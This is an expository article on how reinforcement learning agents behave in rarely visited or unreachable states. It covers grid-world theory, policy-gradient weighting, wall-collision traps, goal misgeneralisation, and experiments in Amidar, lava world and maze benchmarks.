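# How reinforcement learning agents behave at the edges of their training environments

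## What counts as an edge of a training environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers apply it to video games, robot arms and many other problems, but much of the basic work uses grid worlds and mazes, which are small maps of square cells, some of them walls. The agent moves through them one cell at a time. In a small grid, a researcher can list every situation the agent could meet and compute the best move in each. This makes grids convenient for studying what a trained agent does in situations it seldom or never met during training.

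Training rewards and corrects an agent only in the situations it encounters, and its behaviour in all other situations is a by-product of that training. People call these other situations the edge of the training environment. The term covers several different things, which are easier to tell apart using an example grid.

### A grid of twenty-five cells

In a simple example, an agent moves around a five-by-five grid. Each run, or *episode*, starts with the agent in the bottom left corner and ends when it reaches the goal in the top right corner. The *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, which here is just the agent's cell. The *actions* are up, down, left and right. After each action the agent receives a number, the *reward*, which is 1 for the move that enters the goal and 0 for every other move. A problem in this form is a Markov decision process,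 or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every state. To compare policies one adds up the rewards that follow, shrinking each by a *discount factor* γ for every step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The shortest route across the grid takes eight moves, so with γ = 0.9 the total discounted reward from the start, called the *return*, is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. One cell away from the goal, it is 1. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows that policy. The action-value function, Q, gives the expected return if the agent takes a particular action first and then follows the policy. A state's value therefore depends on the policy. The start cell has a value of 0.48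 for an agent that takes a shortest route and 0 for an agent that pushes against the left wall forever.

The grid has 70 shortest routes, all with the same return, but a trained agent will often settle on one.

How the agent arrives at its policy depends on the method. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action and corrects it after each move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

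Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, α is a step size, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes moves at random to explore. The estimates for 25 cells fit in a table. When the input is an image, a neural network called a deep Q-network (DQN) computes them instead. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions that led to high returns more probable. Actor-critic methods do this with both a policy, called the actor, and a critic that estimates values. An action becomes more probable when it turns out better than the critic's estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a popular actor-critic method that limits how far each update can shift the policy.

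The differences between Q-learning and PPO matter when an agent reaches states unlike those it trained on. A single overestimate of an untried action's value can make a Q-learner choose that action. A trained PPO agent chooses actions using only its actor, so errors in its critic no longer affect its choices directly, though they may have impaired what the actor learned during training.

### Borders that block and borders that kill

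Under the usual rule, an agent that tries to move left from the bottom left corner of a grid stays where it is and uses up a step. A move into a wall or the border of the grid is called a *wall collision*. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule in a small cross-shaped grid, where a collision earns a reward of 0 and the episode times out after 20 steps.

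A collision lowers the return only by delaying the agent. One wasted move at the start of the five-by-five grid lowers it from 0.48 to 0.43. But the collision also leaves the state unchanged, so a policy that always picks the same action in the same state will repeat the move until the episode times out.

Some grids penalize collisions. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the classic example, another five-by-five grid with γ = 0.9, in which pushing against the border gives a reward of −1. Two special cells give rewards of 10 and 5 and then move the agent elsewhere on the grid. For an agent that moves at random, the bottom right corner has the lowest value, about −2.0, because half of all moves there hit the border. Even the cell with the reward of 10 has a value of only 8.8, since it sends the agent to the bottom row. The corner is bad only for an agent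 that makes mistakes. An agent that plays perfectly never hits the border, and for that agent the corner has a value of about 11.7.

An edge can also be a cliff, as in *Cliff Walking*, an environment from Gymnasium, a standard library of training environments. Its grid has 4 rows and 12 columns, with the start and the goal in the two bottom corners and a cliff along the ten cells between them. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping onto the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start, and the episode continues until the agent reaches the goal. The shortest route takes 13 moves and runs along the edge of the cliff. A Q-learning agent learns this route but sometimes falls off while it is still making random exploratory moves. Sarsa, a related method whose estimates take those random moves into account, learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid.

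Other designs include a fatal cell. *How language models extrapolate outside the training data* (2024) uses a game in which a language model reads a description of a grid and names its moves. Walls and the border only block movement, but falling into a pit loses the game. In the sample prompt, the pit is in the bottom right corner. The prompt also lists the possible moves at every turn, so the model doesn't have to bump into the border to locate it.

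An agent can avoid an edge for different reasons. It may keep away from a cliff because a large penalty taught it to, or never go near a harmless corner because it had no reason to. In the second case, training has taught it little about what to do there. Ordinary maze walls are also harmless, since they only block movement.

### Three meanings of "edge"

The most literal edge is the physical border, made up of the outermost cells, where at least one action leads to a collision. "Edge" can also mean the states that the agent seldom or never visited in training, wherever they are on the map. It can also mean the limit of the training conditions, which a researcher crosses by changing the environment after training, for instance by moving the goal or adding a wall.

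Even on the small grid, the physical border differs from the edge of what is familiar to the agent. Suppose the agent has settled on going straight up the left side and then right along the top. All nine cells on its route are on the physical border, including the upper left corner, which is very familiar because the agent turns there in every episode. The unfamiliar cells are the whole interior and the other seven border cells. The trained agent never visits the centre cell, though it is as far from the physical border as possible. The bottom right corner is both on the border and off the route.

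If the goal moves to the bottom right corner, the upper left corner stays the same. The agent has stood there thousands of times, but always with the goal in the top right. Whether this counts as a new state depends on what the agent observes. If it observes only its own cell number, its input is the same as before and it will walk its old route. If it observes the whole grid, it receives an input that never occurred in training.

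Failures in the bottom right corner are hard to interpret, because an agent that starts there might fail because the walls confuse it or because it has rarely been there. A fair test would compare the corner with an equally unfamiliar interior cell, but few studies do this. Most of the evidence on "edges" is about altered environments or unfamiliar states, some of which happen to be beside a wall.

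### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) made "seldom or never visited" more precise by classifying states according to how an agent could reach them. *On-policy states* are those the trained agent meets with more than negligible probability when it follows its own policy from a normal start. *Off-policy states* are those that some other policy could reach in the training environment but this agent normally does not. *Unreachable states* are valid states that no policy could reach in that environment.

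One example is a grid in which the agent starts at a fixed cell and must move right at every step, either straight or diagonally up or down. It receives a reward of 1 at the goal. Because each move can take it at most one row up or down, the cells it can reach form a wedge that widens to the right. The upper left and lower left corners lie outside the wedge, and a wall cuts off a third region behind it. The agent can never reach the upper left corner by exploring, but if it were placed there, it could still reach the goal.

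That corner shows why it is worth separating the unreachable from the merely off-policy. Imagine an agent that stores its estimates in a table and explores until it has visited every reachable cell many times. It ends up with accurate values and good moves throughout the wedge, including cells it no longer enters. For the upper left corner its table still holds the number it started with. As Witty and colleagues point out, most people would not say that this agent generalises, and only a test on unreachable states exposes it. Off-policy states are weaker evidence because the agent may have visited them earlier in training, and an outside evaluator often has no record of that. (The group's own experiments used Amidar, a Pac-Man-like video game, and found trained agents brittle to small changes in the board.)

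In a grid where the agent can move in four directions and no area is sealed off, every cell is reachable. The bottom right corner of the five-by-five grid is off-policy for the agent that goes up and then right, but it remains reachable unless someone changes the environment.

The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" can be confusing because they describe learning methods as well as states. PPO is an on-policy method because it learns from moves its current policy has just made, and DQN is off-policy because it can also learn from stored moves that older or more exploratory policies made. An off-policy method can still produce an agent with a very narrow set of on-policy states.

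### Contexts

Many training environments are families of environments. For example, a maze generator may draw a new layout or place the goal somewhere new for each episode. The *context* is whatever the environment sets at the start of an episode and keeps constant until the end, such as the layout, the start cell and the goal cell. A full description of the state includes both the context and whatever changes as the agent moves.

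This multiplies the number of states. If the goal of the five-by-five grid can be in any cell, there are 600 combinations of agent cell and goal cell, not counting those where the agent has already arrived. Training with the goal fixed in the top right corner can reach only 24 of them. When the agent is in the top left corner, for example, the goal could be in any of the 24 other cells, and the agent has met only one of those 24 states in training.

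Weltevrede and colleagues work this out for Four Rooms, a grid of four chambers with a one-cell doorway between neighbours. A context consists of the agent's starting position and orientation, the goal position and the doorway positions. An agent can walk to a new starting position, but it cannot move a doorway or the goal. A test context is therefore reachable only if its doorways and goal match those of a training context. In their main Four Rooms experiments, the agent trained on 200 contexts and then faced 200 unreachable ones, so every state it met in the test was new to it.

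Those test contexts were new to the agent, but they came from the same generator as the training contexts, and a larger training set could have included them. Putting the goal somewhere the generator never puts it is a more severe change, and so is changing the rules of movement. Witty and colleagues classify a change to the rules as transfer to a different task, because the same action in the same state now leads somewhere else. An added wall may or may not count as such a change, depending on what the agent sees. If the agent sees the layout, the wall puts it in an unreachable state, and if it sees only its cell number, the wall changes the rules of movement without changing what the agent sees.

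### Two ways to fail

An agent in an unfamiliar state may perform well, or it can fail in one of two ways. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) were the first to separate these experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In a *capability failure*, the agent stops acting competently and stalls, loops or wanders. In *goal misgeneralisation*, it remains competent but pursues something other than the rewarded goal.

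They illustrate both failures on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they generated by rule. Training has a fixed start and a fixed goal. For the capability failure, they move the start. The policy has memorised only one path, so it takes random steps and recovers only if it lands on that path by chance. For goal misgeneralisation, they move the goal. The policy walks efficiently from any starting point to the cell where the goal used to be. That cell is now a *proxy goal*, a target that coincided with reward in training and no longer does. They consider this failure more dangerous because a competent agent with the wrong target can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas a merely incompetent agent causes accidents.

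A proxy goal and a capability failure can look identical at a wall. If the goal has moved and the agent keeps pushing against the border in the top right corner, it may be stuck there, as it would be in any corner, or it may have learned to go to that corner. The agent's last few steps aren't enough to tell which, but starting it from many other cells can distinguish the two. Short, direct paths to that same corner point to a proxy goal, while stalling at whichever wall the agent reaches first points to a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test that compares how well each explanation predicts the agent's path.

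## Theory: what training leaves undecided in unvisited states

Capability failures and goal misgeneralisation are both possible because training rewards don't determine what an agent does in states it never visited during training. The formula behind policy-gradient methods such as PPO shows this.

### Unvisited states have no weight

A policy-gradient method adjusts a set of numbers, the parameters θ, which determine the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. At each update it estimates how the expected return from the start, J, would change if each parameter changed slightly, and it shifts the parameters in the direction that raises J. The policy gradient theorem gives that direction:

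∇J = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d(s) Σₐ Q(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

The inner sum concerns a single state, and following it moves probability towards the actions with higher Q there. The outer sum adds up these contributions over all states. Each state has a weight d(s), the discounted share of time that the current policy spends in it:

d(s) = (1 − γ) [P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …]

Here P(s₂ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s after two moves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces actor-critic methods, PPO and the simpler REINFORCE back to this theorem.

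When the agent crosses the five-by-five grid by going up and then right, with γ = 0.9, the start cell has a weight of 0.1 and the last cell before the goal has a weight of about 0.05. The centre cell has a weight of 0, so the action the agent would take there doesn't affect the sum.

The same holds for whole policies. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) relies on an older result called the performance difference lemma. The lemma compares the returns of two policies by adding up, over only the states the first policy visits, how much better or worse its actions are according to the second policy's values. If the two policies act alike in all those states, their returns are equal. The agent in the example has 16 cells off its route and four possible actions in each, so 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, deterministic policies take the same route and earn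 the same return of 0.48. Some of them find the goal from anywhere and others walk down to the bottom wall from every cell off the route and stay there, but reward on the usual route does not favour either kind, however much of it the agent receives.

Real agents explore, so the weights of reachable states are rarely exactly zero. But they do shrink as the policy settles, and a small weight slows learning in that state just as a small learning rate would. Agarwal and colleagues proved that if every state has some chance of starting an episode, a policy-gradient method with exact gradients and separate parameters for each state eventually finds the best action in every state. They left open whether this holds when some states never start an episode. Convergence can also be very slow. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs an MDP where this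 happens, and the proof begins by bounding how rarely the policy visits certain states.

The natural policy gradient rescales each update so that, in the same idealised setting, d(s) cancels out. But an agent that learns from experience must still enter a state to find out which action is better there. Tabular Q-learning, likewise, updates Q(s, a) only after the agent has taken action a in state s.

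### What a table does and what a network does

Where reward doesn't decide the behaviour of an agent that uses a lookup table, the table's starting values and the program's way of choosing between equal values do. The programmer sets both, usually without meaning to choose the behaviour. Suppose every entry of a Q-table begins at 0. In a cell the agent never entered, all four actions still have the value 0, and many programs break the tie by taking the first action on the list. If that action is "left", the agent walks left through unvisited cells until it either reaches a cell it has visited or hits a wall, where it stays. If the program breaks ties at random, the same table produces a random walk. A table of action preferences that all start equal also produces a random walk.

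A neural network has no separate entry for each state. The same weights produce the outputs for all states, so an update made in one state changes the outputs in others. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) analyses this with a quantity called the neural tangent kernel. For a small update after action a in state s, the change in the estimate for some other pair (s̄, ā) is roughly

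ΔQ(s̄, ā) ≈ α × K(s̄, ā; s, a) × [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket is the usual Q-learning error. K is large when the two estimates depend on the same weights in similar ways. For a table, K is 1 if the two pairs are identical and 0 otherwise, so the formula reduces to the ordinary update. For a network, K is usually not zero between different pairs. Suppose K for the action "right" were 1 between a cell on the route and itself, and 0.6 between that cell and an unvisited corner. An update that raised the value of "right" by 0.1 on the route would then raise it by 0.06 in the corner. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) notes that a Q-value typically changes even when its state and action are absent from the training batch.

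This helps in the corner, which the agent never visited, if "right" is the best move in both cells. If the corner needs a different move, the network has learned a mistake that no experience there will correct. The kernel formula is more useful for explaining this mechanism than for predicting behavior. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) points out that kernel analysis normally rests on assumptions that don't match reinforcement learning, such as computing each update from the full dataset instead of a batch.

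### Why a wall is an easy mistake

An invented example, a corridor of five cells in a row, shows how small an error can trap an agent. Entering the rightmost cell ends the episode with a reward of 1, every other move gives 0, and γ is 0.9. The agent can choose up, down, left or right, but moving up or down always hits a wall. From left to right, the first four cells have optimal values of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

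If the agent plays perfectly after a collision in state s, it obtains V(s) one step late, which is worth γV(s). The collision therefore costs

V(s) − γV(s) = (1 − γ)V(s)

A step away from the goal is worse. The cell to the left has a value of γV(s), and the agent arrives there one step later, so the move is worth γ²V(s) and costs (1 − γ²)V(s). These are the optimal action values:

| Cell, from the left | Right | Up or down | Left |
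|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.656 (also a wall) |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

In the first cell, the correct move is worth only 0.073 more than a collision. If the agent's estimates are 0.69 for "right" and 0.70 for "up", each is off by less than 0.05, but a greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, chooses "up" and collides. The collision changes neither its state nor its estimates, so it keeps choosing "up" until the episode times out.

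The margin narrows as γ approaches 1 and as distance from the goal increases. It is about 0.014 at twenty moves from the goal with γ = 0.9. A collision penalty would add directly to the margin.

During training, updates would soon correct this error. The first collision gives no reward and leads back to a state whose best estimate is 0.70, so the update moves the value of "up" towards 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.63. With a step size of 0.1, two collisions bring it below 0.69, and the agent then goes right. The agent gets stuck only when learning has stopped and it reaches a state it never visited in training. Charniak found in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (2020) that deep Q-learners do fall into endless loops in unfamiliar states.

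The margin is so small because the Q-value of a collision is calculated as if the agent collides once and then plays perfectly. An agent that always takes the same action in the same state would keep colliding and get a return of 0, so it loses the full 0.729, ten times the difference in Q-values. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, identified this mismatch as a general weakness of Q-values. The "action gap" is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. They proposed a new update rule based on the assumption that the agent will repeat any action that leaves the state unchanged. In the corridor, this gives a wall collision the value 0, since Q = γQ has no other solution. The gap in the first cell grows from 0.073 to 0.729. In the second cell it grows only from 0.081 to 0.154, because stepping left is now the second-best action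 and the rule doesn't correct for loops that pass through two cells.

They tested the idea on a simulated bicycle that an agent must balance and steer to a goal a kilometre away. The agent stored its values in a coarse grid. Early on, the standard rule produced policies that circled the goal forever, while the new rule soon produced policies that reached it. As in the corridor, the failing agent keeps taking actions that look only slightly worse than the best one and never makes up the loss.

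Randomness can also free a stuck agent. Suppose that in the first cell a policy gives "up" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4. An agent that always takes the most probable action stays there forever, but one that samples from these probabilities leaves after 2.5 moves on average. If it then plays correctly, its expected return is about 0.63, compared with the optimal 0.729. A greedy agent that takes a uniformly random action one time in ten also escapes, but it needs 40 moves on average because only a quarter of its random actions go right. Its expected return is about 0.15. The same small error can therefore delay an agent or make it fail completely, depending on how the agent turns its outputs into actions.

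### When a fully visible maze is partly hidden

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that randomness like that in the corridor can be part of the best possible behaviour for any agent with limited training, not just a way to compensate for bad estimates.

They start from the standard fact that in an MDP, where the agent sees the full state, some deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal. This assumes that the agent has learned what each state implies. An agent that has trained on 200 mazes may see every wall of a new maze and still not know which way to go. Many rules for reading mazes fit all 200 training mazes equally well but give different directions in this one. The agent can't tell from the screen which rule is correct, so part of the situation is in effect hidden from it.

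Ghosh and colleagues express this as a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose state the agent sees only in part. They start with a probability distribution over the MDPs the agent might face and update it on the training data. Each test episode begins with a random draw of one MDP from the updated distribution. The agent sees its state in that MDP but not which MDP it is in. They call this an *epistemic POMDP* because the hidden part comes from the agent's lack of knowledge. If the initial distribution is right, a policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return at test time. The best policy for new situations is therefore the best policy for the POMDP, which generally uses memory. The best policy without memory is generally random to some degree.

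One of their experiments closely resembles the corridor. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must name its category. A correct answer ends the episode, while a wrong one gives a reward of −1 and leaves the same picture in place, like a wall collision with a penalty. They trained a DQN on 10,000 pictures and gave it the result of every possible answer to each picture from the start, so poor exploration can't explain its behavior. On new pictures, the agent either answered correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer until time ran out. It did worse than both a version that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that tried the categories from most to least likely, although all three performed equally well in training.

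Suppose there are two categories, and the training data make one 80% likely for a new picture and the other 20%. An agent that always guesses the more likely category never finishes in a fifth of cases. An agent with memory guesses the more likely category first and then the other, and makes 0.2 mistakes on average. The best policy without memory or discounting chooses each category with a probability proportional to the square root of its likelihood. It guesses the more likely category two thirds of the time and makes 0.8 mistakes on average.

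The best policy may also take actions that would be wrong if the agent knew more. In another of their examples, a robot must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a map, which worked perfectly in every zoo where the robot trained, or look through the enclosure windows, which is slower but works 95% of the time in any zoo. Ordinary training favours the map because it is always better in the training zoos. In a new zoo, looking through the windows is better unless the robot reads unfamiliar maps correctly more than 95% of the time.

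Adding noise to every action isn't necessarily a good solution, as Ghosh and colleagues prove with a branching path that ends in many exits. The goal is equally likely to be at the far left or far right exit, and the agent returns to the top after a wrong exit. The best policy without memory flips a coin at the first fork and then keeps going the same way, which finds the goal half the time on each descent. If a policy also turns the wrong way with a probability of 0.1 at each later fork, its chance per descent falls to about 19% with ten forks. A maze agent should likewise act decisively in mazes like those it trained on and explore when it has reason to be unsure.

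They built an approximation of such an agent, called LEEP. It trains four PPO policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels, with a penalty for differences between the policies. For each action, LEEP takes the highest probability that any of the four policies gives it, then rescales these values to add up to 1. When the four policies favour the same action, the combined policy usually takes it, and when they favour different actions, it spreads its probability across them. They tested LEEP on Procgen, a set of video games that generate new levels automatically. After training on 200 levels, LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, LEEP avoided a decline seen in PPO, whose score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started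 from.

A PPO agent that does worse than chance in new mazes fits the theory well. Training has made it confident in its actions, which in an unfamiliar maze can be worse than moving at random. The PPO agent also had a bonus for keeping its actions varied, so the comparison isn't simply between random and deterministic behaviour. Still, LEEP's higher scores don't prove that it helps for the reason the theory gives. An ensemble of four policies without the penalty also beat PPO, though by less than LEEP did, so some of the gain may come from combining several networks. The scores are for whole levels, so they don't show whether PPO lost time at walls, in loops or on the way to the wrong place.

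### What the theory predicts

Some predictions follow for agents in grids. Agents with identical training scores may behave differently off their usual routes. An agent that samples its actions should get stuck at walls less often than one that always takes the action it ranks highest. Broad exploration should help even when the final policy never visits the extra states. In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) state a guarantee for the ideal case: a policy that is optimal in every state reachable in training is also optimal when a test starts in any of those states. There is no such guarantee for unreachable states.

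How bad can the unvisited states be? Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a policy is nearly optimal wherever the agent has been and arbitrary everywhere else. If it is exactly optimal in the visited part, its loss is at most

d(unvisited) × Vmax / (1 − γ)

where d(unvisited) is the discounted share of time it spends in unvisited situations and Vmax is the highest possible value. With γ = 0.9 and no negative rewards, this limit is as large as the worst possible loss once d(unvisited) reaches 10%. Beyond that point it rules nothing out. Mustakim and Lehnert conclude that an agent can do well in new situations only if it treats them as equivalent to ones it knows. In a maze, this might mean responding to "the goal is to the right and the way is clear" regardless of the cell.

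Whether training produces such an equivalence depends on more than the reward. Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) worked this out exactly for a simple system in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*. The state is a list of D numbers, and a controller multiplies it by a matrix to choose an action that should bring the state to zero. When the starting states used in training don't cover every direction, infinitely many controllers are perfect in training, and they differ arbitrarily in the directions left out. If policy gradient starts from a controller that does nothing, the trained controller still does nothing in any direction absent from every state visited in training, just as a table entry for an unvisited state keeps its initial value.

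They also built a system that, before the controller has learned anything, carries a single starting state through all D directions in turn, so policy gradient learns useful responses in all of them. With D = 5 and episodes of 20 steps, the remaining error in the untrained directions is at most about a tenth of what it would be for a controller that ignored them. The finished controller brings its training start to zero immediately and never passes through those other directions. It handles them well because the system passed through them before the controller had learned anything. For a grid agent, this suggests that wandering early in training may affect later behavior, although nothing in these linear systems corresponds to a wall.

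No comparable calculation gives the direction a neural network will choose in an unfamiliar corner of a maze. The choice can depend on the initial weights, the architecture, how the grid is encoded as input, and accidental patterns that the agent's own route created (known as policy confounding). *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move further from the training data, a network's predictions often approach a constant, close to the best single answer it could give without seeing the input. For the agent that went up four times and right four times, that answer would be "up" or "right" with equal probability. In the original grid, this would take it to the goal from any cell. If the goal moved to the bottom right corner, the same tendency would leave the agent in the top right corner, as if that corner were a proxy goal.

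## Placing agents in states they could not have reached

Theory does not determine what an agent will do in an unfamiliar state, so researchers put trained agents in such states and watch them. Witty and colleagues did this in the video game Amidar.

### A copy of Amidar with movable parts

The player in Amidar walks along tracks made up of 88 line segments and earns a reward the first time it covers each one. Five enemies patrol the same tracks, and touching one ends the episode. The game always starts the same way and the enemies follow a fixed timetable, so a trained agent sees little variety. Witty and colleagues wrote their own version, Intervenidar, in which an experimenter can move the player, the enemies or the tracks.

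They trained a DQN with several improvements that were standard at the time. It saw the last four screens in greyscale, and its reward levelled off after about 50 million actions. To test it in off-policy states, they let a game run for between 100 and 900 steps before the agent took over, and produced the unusual position in one of three ways:

- In *human starts*, the agent took over from a recorded human game. Four people had played 30 games each.
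- In *agent swaps*, a different trained agent played the opening.
- In the third method, the agent played the opening itself and then made 10 or 20 random moves.

To create states the agent could not have reached, the researchers changed the board before the game began. They made five kinds of change, none chosen to trick the agent. A low score might only mean that the changed game is harder, so they also trained a new agent under each change. The last column gives each new agent's return as a share of the original agent's return in the ordinary game.

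| Change | Size of the change | Return of an agent trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Track added | One vertical segment | 94% |
| Player moved | Random free tile, not next to an enemy | 90% |
| Segments already filled | One to four | 77% |
| Enemy shifted | One enemy, 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Enemies removed | One to four | 14% |

The 14% is strange because fewer enemies should make the game easier. Training may have gone badly in that condition, so the figure is a poor benchmark. The other four figures show that an agent can learn to play the changed games fairly well.

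### Standing still

The original agent played badly in these states. Filling in a segment leaves the player with less to do, yet in one example a single filled segment cut the agent's reward by a factor of ten. Filling in segments and moving the player hurt its performance most overall. In both conditions the agent mostly stood still and often finished the episode without covering a single segment. This is a capability failure, since the agent wasn't heading for any target, even a wrong one. The new starting tiles were scattered across the board, so the result doesn't show whether the agent did worse on the outer tracks than on the inner ones.

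Witty and colleagues also compared the agent's predictions with what it went on to earn. The *value estimate error* of a state s is

VEE(s) = v̂(s) − v(s)

where v̂(s) is the return the network predicts and v(s) is the return the agent then obtains by following its own policy. If the network predicts 10 and the agent stands still and earns nothing, the error is 10. In the ordinary game the errors were small and about as often negative as positive. In off-policy and unreachable states the agent consistently overestimated, and the overestimates were largest where it earned least.

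Witty and colleagues concluded that the agent's ability to choose good actions is related to its ability to judge the value of a state. But part of this relationship is built into the measure. If a network predicted 10 everywhere, its error would be 1 in a state where the agent earns 9, but 8 in a state where it earns 2. The overestimates show that the network's predictions failed to fall when the agent's play got worse. They don't show that overestimating made the agent stand still, because adding the same amount to every Q-value would not change which action a DQN chooses.

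### Distance from the training states

Witty and colleagues then measured how far the network's internal representations of test states were from those of training states. For each state, they used the output of the last hidden layer, a list of numbers from which the network computes the Q-values. The states with moved players or filled segments, where the agent did worst, were also the furthest from the training states by this measure.

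This correlation between conditions does not show that the agent failed because the states looked unfamiliar to the network. Moving the player changes its distance from familiar states, but it also changes which segments are nearby and when the enemies arrive. A large distance does not always cause a mistake, because the list of numbers can change a lot while the network still ranks the same action highest. Witty and colleagues point out that a network can also fail at a small distance, by treating two states as alike when they need different actions. A causal test would have to change the distance while keeping the game position the same.

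Their training experiments give stronger evidence because they controlled the cause. One agent made 50 random moves at the start of every training episode. It beat the original agent in every condition, and its reward was almost twice the original's after human starts and under all five changes to the board. With a shifted enemy, it scored nearly as well as the agent trained for that change. Random moves can't add a track or remove an enemy, so this agent had never trained on the changed boards. Training on more varied reachable states had improved its behaviour in unreachable ones. This is possible under the theory but not guaranteed.

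Smaller fully connected layers also helped, and so, slightly, did stopping before the training reward levelled off.

In a further experiment, Witty and colleagues froze each network's early layers, which process the image, and retrained the rest for 25 million steps in a version of the game with different enemy movements. The agents originally trained with random opening moves had no consistent advantage. Their greater robustness apparently did not come only from better general-purpose image processing, and it is unclear what else the more varied training improved.

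### Changing one thing at a time

A human start changes the player's position, the enemies' positions and the filled segments together, so if the agent fails, any of these could be responsible. When an experimenter moves only the player and leaves the rest of the starting board alone, a drop in reward must come from that change. The experiment identifies what the agent is sensitive to, but not what happens inside the network.

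Placing an agent in a state it could not have reached can also expose a dependence that nobody would notice in normal play. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) describes an experiment that changed only the score displayed on the Amidar screen. The agent played worse, even though the best move doesn't depend on the score. In ordinary games the score rises as the player covers segments, so the agent could use it to track its progress along its usual route. That would be policy confounding, but the experiment shows only that the displayed score affects how the agent plays.

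Some agents are less fragile. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *Toybox*, extended the approach to Space Invaders and Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. They launched the ball at 72 angles, 5 degrees apart, and a PPO agent coped with most of them, including angles it may never have met in training. It scored nothing when the ball flew horizontally, but no player could have scored, because the ball never reaches the bricks or the paddle. It also failed on some vertical launches, where it kept hitting the ball straight up from the centre of the paddle and made no progress.

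Agents may recover more easily in Breakout than in Amidar, because a few bounces can bring the ball back to a familiar angle, whereas a player who stands still doesn't get back to familiar positions. The agents also used different learning methods, so we can't tell from the two studies which of these differences mattered.

### Moving the lava

A year before the Amidar study, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a simpler test of the same kind. In its *lava world*, the agent must cross a safe bridge over a lake of lava to reach a goal. The agent trains on a single map, then is tested with the bridge shifted one cell up or down. No action can move the bridge, so the agent could not have reached the test states during training.

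The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, an extended DQN, and A2C, an actor-critic method, for a million steps each. They ran each method with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. On the shifted maps Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the entire episode, which gives a return of −100.

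The agents' input contained a number for every cell, so it showed the lava's new position. But the lava had been in the same place in every training episode, so a network could ignore those numbers and memorise the route without losing any reward. Leike and colleagues used only one training map for this reason. With many maps, the test map would have been another example of something the agent had practised.

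An agent can also bump into a wall as a learned strategy rather than from unfamiliarity, as another grid in the same collection shows. There the agent chooses between two boxes, and an opponent tries to predict its choice and put the reward in the other box, so the best strategy is to be unpredictable. Rainbow, whose only source of randomness is its exploratory moves, learned to push against a wall until one of these moves carried it left or right. This worked until the share of random moves fell to 1% during training. If half of those go sideways, the agent waits 200 steps on average, twice the length of an episode.

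### From one map to ten thousand

If training on a single map leads an agent to memorise it, training on more maps should help. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) measured how many maps are needed. Their agents walked around mazes, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding objects with negative ones. The highest possible score was 2.1 in every maze. The researchers trained the agents with A3C, another actor-critic method, on between 10 and 10,000 mazes and tested them on new mazes from the same generator.

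They compared two kinds of network. A fully connected network has separate weights for every position in the image, while a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere, so what it learns about an object in one place carries over to others. These are the scores in the easiest type of maze, averaged over the three agents of each kind that did best in training:

| Training mazes | Training score, both kinds | New mazes, fully connected | New mazes, convolutional |
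|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

The training score is perfect in every row, so it gives no hint of how an agent will do in a new maze.

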